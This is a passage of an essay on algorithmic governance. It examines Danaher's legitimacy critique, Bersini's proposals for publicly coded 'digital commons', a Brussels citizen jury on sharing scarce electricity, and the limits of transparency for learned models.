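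Research on public-sector blockchain still consists largely of proposals. In *Blockchain Technology for Public Services*, Lakadawala, Dzigbede and Chen (2026) reviewed 50 academic studies from 2021 to 2025 and identified eight areas of application, including digital identity, voting, health records and property registration. Only 27% of the studies presented empirical use cases. In Kazakhstan and Australia, researchers proposed property systems. A Nigerian proposal aimed to remove "ghost workers", who exist only on the government payroll. In the United Kingdom, a team built a proof of concept to let Companies House, which keeps about 4.8 million business records, share data with the tax authority and the land registry.

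Some of the quantitative evidence concerns opinions. One study asked 387 people in Uzbekistan how they viewed blockchain voting, but their views are weak evidence of whether such a system would run a sound election. A survey of 304 health professionals in India found that blockchain improved supply chains, but it relied on the respondents' own assessments. The review covers only academic work on national or international government, and its last search was in July 2025, so it could have missed working systems that nobody had studied.

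Governments that use blockchain mostly reject the first quality Bersini praised. Lakadawala and colleagues found that governments favour "permissioned" networks, in which an authority decides who may take part, or hybrids of permissioned and public networks. Several agencies may share the record, but central government keeps oversight. This is sensible for health files and lets officials correct errors, but citizens still have to trust the government.

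Legal scholars have shifted their attention too. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, chose to concentrate on rules as code while cryptocurrency projects were collapsing. It called rules-as-code initiatives "very real".

Bersini may have moved on from blockchain as well, but the evidence is thin. *Hugues Bersini, Algocratie*, Erraji's short summary of the 2023 talk, does not mention blockchain, and neither do the library subject headings for the book. He next proposed personal carbon quotas managed by algorithms, in *Pour un compte carbone individuel* (2025). TheMerode's *Coding the future of planetary governance*, the announcement of a talk he gave in Brussels that December, does not mention blockchain either. A carbon quota needs a register of what each person has left and a rule for what happens when it runs out, and an ordinary government database could handle both.

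## Who should write the code

Danaher's case against algocracy starts from legitimacy, which public decisions need if the state is to have the right to enforce them. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. Treating witnesses cruelly would be wrong even if it led to more accurate verdicts, and treating them respectfully would not make up for bad decisions. He holds that the procedure must let people take part in public decisions and understand them. Data-mining algorithms, which search large datasets for patterns, make both harder, so growing reliance on them threatens legitimacy even when they get better results than officials.

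Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. A traditional warehouse keeps books with books, so a worker can learn where things are. Amazon's "chaotic storage" software puts each item wherever there is space, and workers need the software to find it again. They know the purpose of the system, but none of them could run the warehouse without it. Danaher fears that governments could become similarly dependent on algorithms by adopting one useful system after another.

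He does not demand that everyone read the code, but taxpayers must be able to examine and challenge the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just be told that it does so. Danaher objects to the obvious remedy of having people review the algorithm. Few citizens could do this themselves, he argues, and judges would have to believe whatever the specialists told them, so rule by experts would replace rule by algorithm.

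*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes an earlier step in the argument. It holds that opacity destroys legitimacy only by leading to violations of people's rights. For example, if an office refuses a benefit without explanation, the claimant cannot contest the refusal, and a good appeals procedure might help her more than a seat on the programming team. However, an appeal usually comes after the harm and concerns one person's case. It gives her no say in the rule itself, so Danaher's demand for participation still matters when a government is choosing the rule.

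### Bersini's three groups

Bersini's proposal can serve as an answer to Danaher, whether or not Bersini intended it as one. People could take part by writing the software, and they could understand it because the code would be public. In his 2018 slides, Bersini assigns public software projects to three groups of developers: neutral experts recognised by their peers, citizens drawn by lot, and elected politicians, who handle ideological conflicts. Citicode, from the 2023 talk, would also rely on citizens to make algorithms more legitimate, but Erraji's summary gives no procedure, such as how many citizens would take part or who would make the final decision.

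Bersini returned to the idea on 17 November 2025, in his farewell talk at FARI's annual conference, announced as "Numerical commons are the only democratic path for the algorithms that shape us" ("numerical" here means digital, from the French *numérique*). Hannaert and Jousset report in *AI, Robots, & Us* that he warned that algorithmic and political power are merging, which can weaken democratic oversight. His examples included school admissions, vaccination, travel in Brussels and local energy sharing. This time he wanted technical experts, specialists in the field concerned, citizens drawn by lot and, "when needed", elected officials.

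Adding specialists is an improvement, since a programmer who can write a scheduling system for hospital scanners may not know which patients can wait. The politicians' role is less clear. Somebody has to notice that a choice is ideological before calling them in, and many such choices look technical, like the weight on CO2 in the travel planner. If an expert picks a number to get the program running and nobody asks about it, the expert has settled a political conflict alone. The experts would need to list every setting that changes who gains and who loses, and any citizen on the project should be able to refer a setting to the politicians.

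Even then, the citizens who take part are a tiny share of those who have to live with the result. Alnemr's *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut* builds on the philosopher Cristina Lafont's criticism of "shortcuts" that bypass citizens when governments make decisions. Alnemr counts algorithmic decisions among these shortcuts because they skip public deliberation and justification, and she sees limits in using other shortcuts to repair the damage. A small panel can be a shortcut too, because if 20 people in Brussels understand an algorithm, more than a million others still have to trust them. Elected politicians ease this problem because voters can remove them, which is a reason to involve them in every project that constrains people.

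### Code as a commons

A digital commons is software or data that a community owns and maintains together and can inspect. Bersini takes the idea from Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for her work on how communities manage shared resources. In an interview for Gresea's *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle* (2026), a magazine issue on AI from a Brussels research group, he contrasted handing a shared resource to a private company with having its users agree on collective rules.

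Unlike a shared pasture, which too many cows will ruin, a program isn't used up when a million people copy it. But its maintainers' time is scarce, and so is the authority to accept changes. Bersini's example in 2018 was GitHub, a website where programmers publish and revise code. Anyone can read a public project there and propose a correction, but its maintainers decide whether to adopt it. Open code therefore lets citizens inspect software and suggest changes, but doesn't necessarily give them a vote.

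Bersini told Gresea that some open-source projects have "dictators", naming Linus Torvalds at Linux and Guido van Rossum at Python. The Python example is out of date, since van Rossum gave up the role in 2018 and core developers now elect a five-member council. This helps Bersini's case, because it shows that a software commons can replace a dictator with elections. But the voters are programmers who contribute to Python, and a public benefits system would also have to answer to people who have never written code.

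GitHub is also an awkward example for someone who wants to take power back from the American platforms, because Microsoft had agreed to buy it in June 2018, three months before Bersini presented his slides. A community can move its code elsewhere, since every full copy includes the project's history, but it would have to rebuild its discussions and habits on a new site.

By 2026 Bersini was using Brussels as an example of the platforms' power. He told Gresea that the city has in effect delegated control of its traffic to Waze and Google Maps, and that a resident with a complaint about Waze does not know whom to phone. He would like a Brussels version of such an app that redirects traffic as soon as roadworks begin. He thinks Europe should negotiate with the companies for their algorithms and then add local functions.

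Open software has not been enough to achieve this. Bersini and students at UCLouvain used the open map OpenStreetMap to build a planner for trips that combine several means of transport. By his account, the Brussels transport company STIB turned it down because combined travel was not its business, then launched its own planner, Floya, six years later. He also told Gresea that FARI had worked on many projects but none had been put to as much practical use in Brussels as he wanted. He blames administrative inertia, a habit of calling in consultants, and public salaries too low to attract the best programmers. A digital commons also needs a public body willing to run the software and pay people to maintain it.

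### The Brussels electricity jury

The introduction to Bersini at UM6P credits him with concrete projects to involve citizens in designing algorithms, notably through FARI. But he told Gresea that he had wanted FARI to lead such experiments and "nous n'y sommes jamais parvenus" ("we never managed it"). He thought citizens' assemblies, such as France's climate convention, worked rather well, but said none of the experiments he had read about had produced a collectively written algorithm.

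FARI did support a citizen jury that tested part of the idea, whether ordinary residents could set rules for an AI system. It was not a trial of Citicode. A citizen jury is a small group of residents, chosen by lot to reflect the population, who study a question and make recommendations. This one considered a hypothetical system that would share out electricity among Brussels households when there was not enough for everyone. Ana Pop Stefanija, a researcher at VUB, explained the process in Rogliano and Pop Stefanija's interview, *Ana Pop Stefanija*.

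More than a hundred people volunteered, and the organisers used a lottery algorithm to choose 20 who reflected the region's mix of ages, incomes, education and neighbourhoods. The jurors met for 24 hours over three Saturdays, at least two weeks apart. A computer scientist and a legal scholar explained the benefits and risks of such a system. The jurors then discussed whose needs should come first, considering their own homes and then their neighbours. They also wrote hopeful and bleak stories about a future with the system and illustrated them with an image generator.

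They agreed on seven guiding principles, including that the system should be fair and meet everyone's primary needs, and that it should be impartial and exclude discriminatory data. They also identified 29 kinds of household and gave priority to five. Pop Stefanija was struck by their solidarity, since they wanted people who need less electricity to give some up for those who need more. These results count against the assumption that ordinary people cannot handle such questions.

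The jury took about nine months, though, including four of preparation and three of analysis, and FARI's partners had to pay the jurors, an outside organiser and caterers. Twenty people attending for 24 hours would together spend 480 hours on one imaginary system, and a regional government may run hundreds of real ones. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) add in *Deliberating the algorithmic future* that many jurors dropped out, even though the sessions were paid and held at weekends. Dropouts can undo the careful selection, because parents of small children and people who work on Saturdays are likely to find it hardest to stay.

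A government could keep the cost down by reserving juries for systems that can do serious harm, such as a program that cuts off electricity but not one that suggests cycling routes. Pop Stefanija proposes a permanent citizen jury on AI, which would not have to be set up from scratch each time. Bersini points out that European cities face much the same problems, so they could share solutions. Consulting citizens this way is not unusual. Pop Stefanija and Heyman cite an OECD database with 733 cases up to 2023, on subjects from city planning to water charges. Very few concerned AI, and they suggest their own may be the only one about a particular AI technology still in development.

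They found a more serious flaw in their own design, which money would not fix. They had used "guidance ethics", a method for steering a new technology into society that does not let participants ask whether to use it at all. The jurors could set conditions for the electricity system but could not reject it. Citicode could easily repeat this mistake, because the government would invite citizens to help write an algorithm only after someone had decided to have one. A jury considering whether to hand a decision to software should be able to recommend leaving it with people.

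### From principles to code

Pop Stefanija told Rogliano that coding the jury's results into an algorithm would be "a real challenge". Suppose, for example, that three homes need 4 kilowatts between them but only 3 are available.

| Rule | Home with an oxygen machine (needs 1 kW) | Family with a baby (needs 2 kW) | Single adult (needs 1 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1 kW | 1 kW | 1 kW |
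| In proportion to need | 0.75 kW | 1.5 kW | 0.75 kW |
| Vulnerable homes first | 1 kW | 2 kW | Nothing |

A programmer could defend each rule as fair. Equal shares leave the family with half the heating it needs, and proportional shares could stop the oxygen machine. Putting vulnerable homes first leaves the single adult in the dark. The last rule probably comes closest to the solidarity the jurors wanted, but the software can apply it only if it has data on who is ill. The jurors also wanted to exclude discriminatory data, so somebody has to decide whether health records count as discriminatory. If the programmers decide alone, they are making policy. Pop Stefanija and Heyman warn that a jury's output can end up as vague and ineffective as the expert ethics guidelines it was meant to improve on.

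The French climate convention had a committee of lawyers to help citizens turn their proposals into legal text. A software jury could work with programmers in the same way, provided the jurors return to check the result. They could do this without reading code, by writing test cases such as "a home with an oxygen machine always gets enough power to run it" and rejecting any program that fails one. Jurors can judge the outcome of a test case better than they can judge code, and software developers already use tests like these.

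Test cases matter more now that language models let a group of citizens turn a plain description into working code without years of training. But Danaher considered personal AI helpers in 2016 and objected that most people would depend on someone else to build them, which brings back rule by experts. If jurors use a large platform's model to write the code, they depend on the kind of company Bersini wanted to escape. They can at least check whether the program passes their tests without trusting the company's explanation.

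WeBuildAI, a framework that researchers tried with a food charity in Pittsburgh in 2019, came closer to collective authorship than the Brussels jury. The charity had to decide which organisation should receive each food donation. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance and local poverty. Software used these choices to build a model of each participant's priorities. Participants could also state their priorities directly, and they chose whichever of the two models represented them better. When a donation arrived, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients and the system combined the rankings.

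The researchers used a voting method called the Borda count. With three candidates, each model's first choice gets 2 points, its second gets 1 and its third gets none. Suppose three models rank a shelter first, then a school, then a clinic, while two rank the school first, then the clinic, then the shelter. The school wins with 7 points to the shelter's 6 and the clinic's 2, although a majority vote would have chosen the shelter. Participants supplied the priorities, but the researchers' choice of voting method could still change who got the food.

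The participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and the resulting algorithm distributed food more fairly. Building it also exposed inconsistencies in the charity's earlier decisions. This is good evidence that people without programming skills can shape working software, and it weakens Bersini's complaint that nobody has written an algorithm collectively. But a charity giving away food has an easier task than a state cutting off power, since the people it passes over miss out on a donation rather than lose something they already had.

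### Open code and learned models

In his 2018 slides, Bersini praised the predictions of neural networks and called for fully transparent software, but the two are in conflict. The program that runs a neural network can be short, and much the same program can recommend films or flag benefit claims. Its behavior depends on the numbers it learned in training, often millions or billions of them. If a city published the code and all those numbers, a resident would still not learn why the model flagged her claim.

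Danaher raised this problem in 2016, along with two others: companies and governments keep algorithms secret, and a new program usually runs on top of many older ones, so understanding one part may explain little. Bersini's digital commons would deal with the secrecy, but making code public does not make a learned model intelligible. Researchers still cannot fully explain how a large model reaches its results. According to Danaher, many researchers seem to call a model interpretable if trained colleagues can understand it. He considers this insufficient for political purposes. Under that standard, a resident flagged by the model would still have to take the specialists' word for the reason.

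Openness still helps, because outsiders with the whole model can experiment on it. They can submit two benefit claims that are identical except for the claimant's nationality and see whether the scores differ. This test can reveal discrimination even if nobody understands the network, though it can miss a model that uses postcode as a substitute for nationality. Residents may know which substitutes to test for. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) describes public participation as a way to increase transparency, and co-design toolkits let people with no design training contribute concrete ideas.

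Citizens might also accept some opacity if they had the choice. In British citizen juries that weighed explanations against accuracy, participants cared less about explanations in healthcare than in other fields. That makes sense for a scan, where a patient mainly wants the right diagnosis and doctors can later check it, but less so for a fraud score, because someone the state accuses needs to know what to respond to.

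The best reply to the objection is to keep learned models away from the choices that people most need to understand. Bersini now favours small, simple algorithms, partly because he considers the new generative AI an ecological disaster. He described one to Gresea that his team developed with AIEG, a small energy network operator in Wallonia. It is used when solar panels produce more power than the network can take. It predicts production and consumption, then divides the surplus in proportion to expected consumption. The prediction can come from a learned model, since engineers can compare it with what happens later that day. The rule for dividing the power fits in one sentence, so a jury could judge it without a computer scientist. Jurors could see that it works well enough for a surplus, but that in a shortage it would give the most electricity to whoever was expected to use the most.
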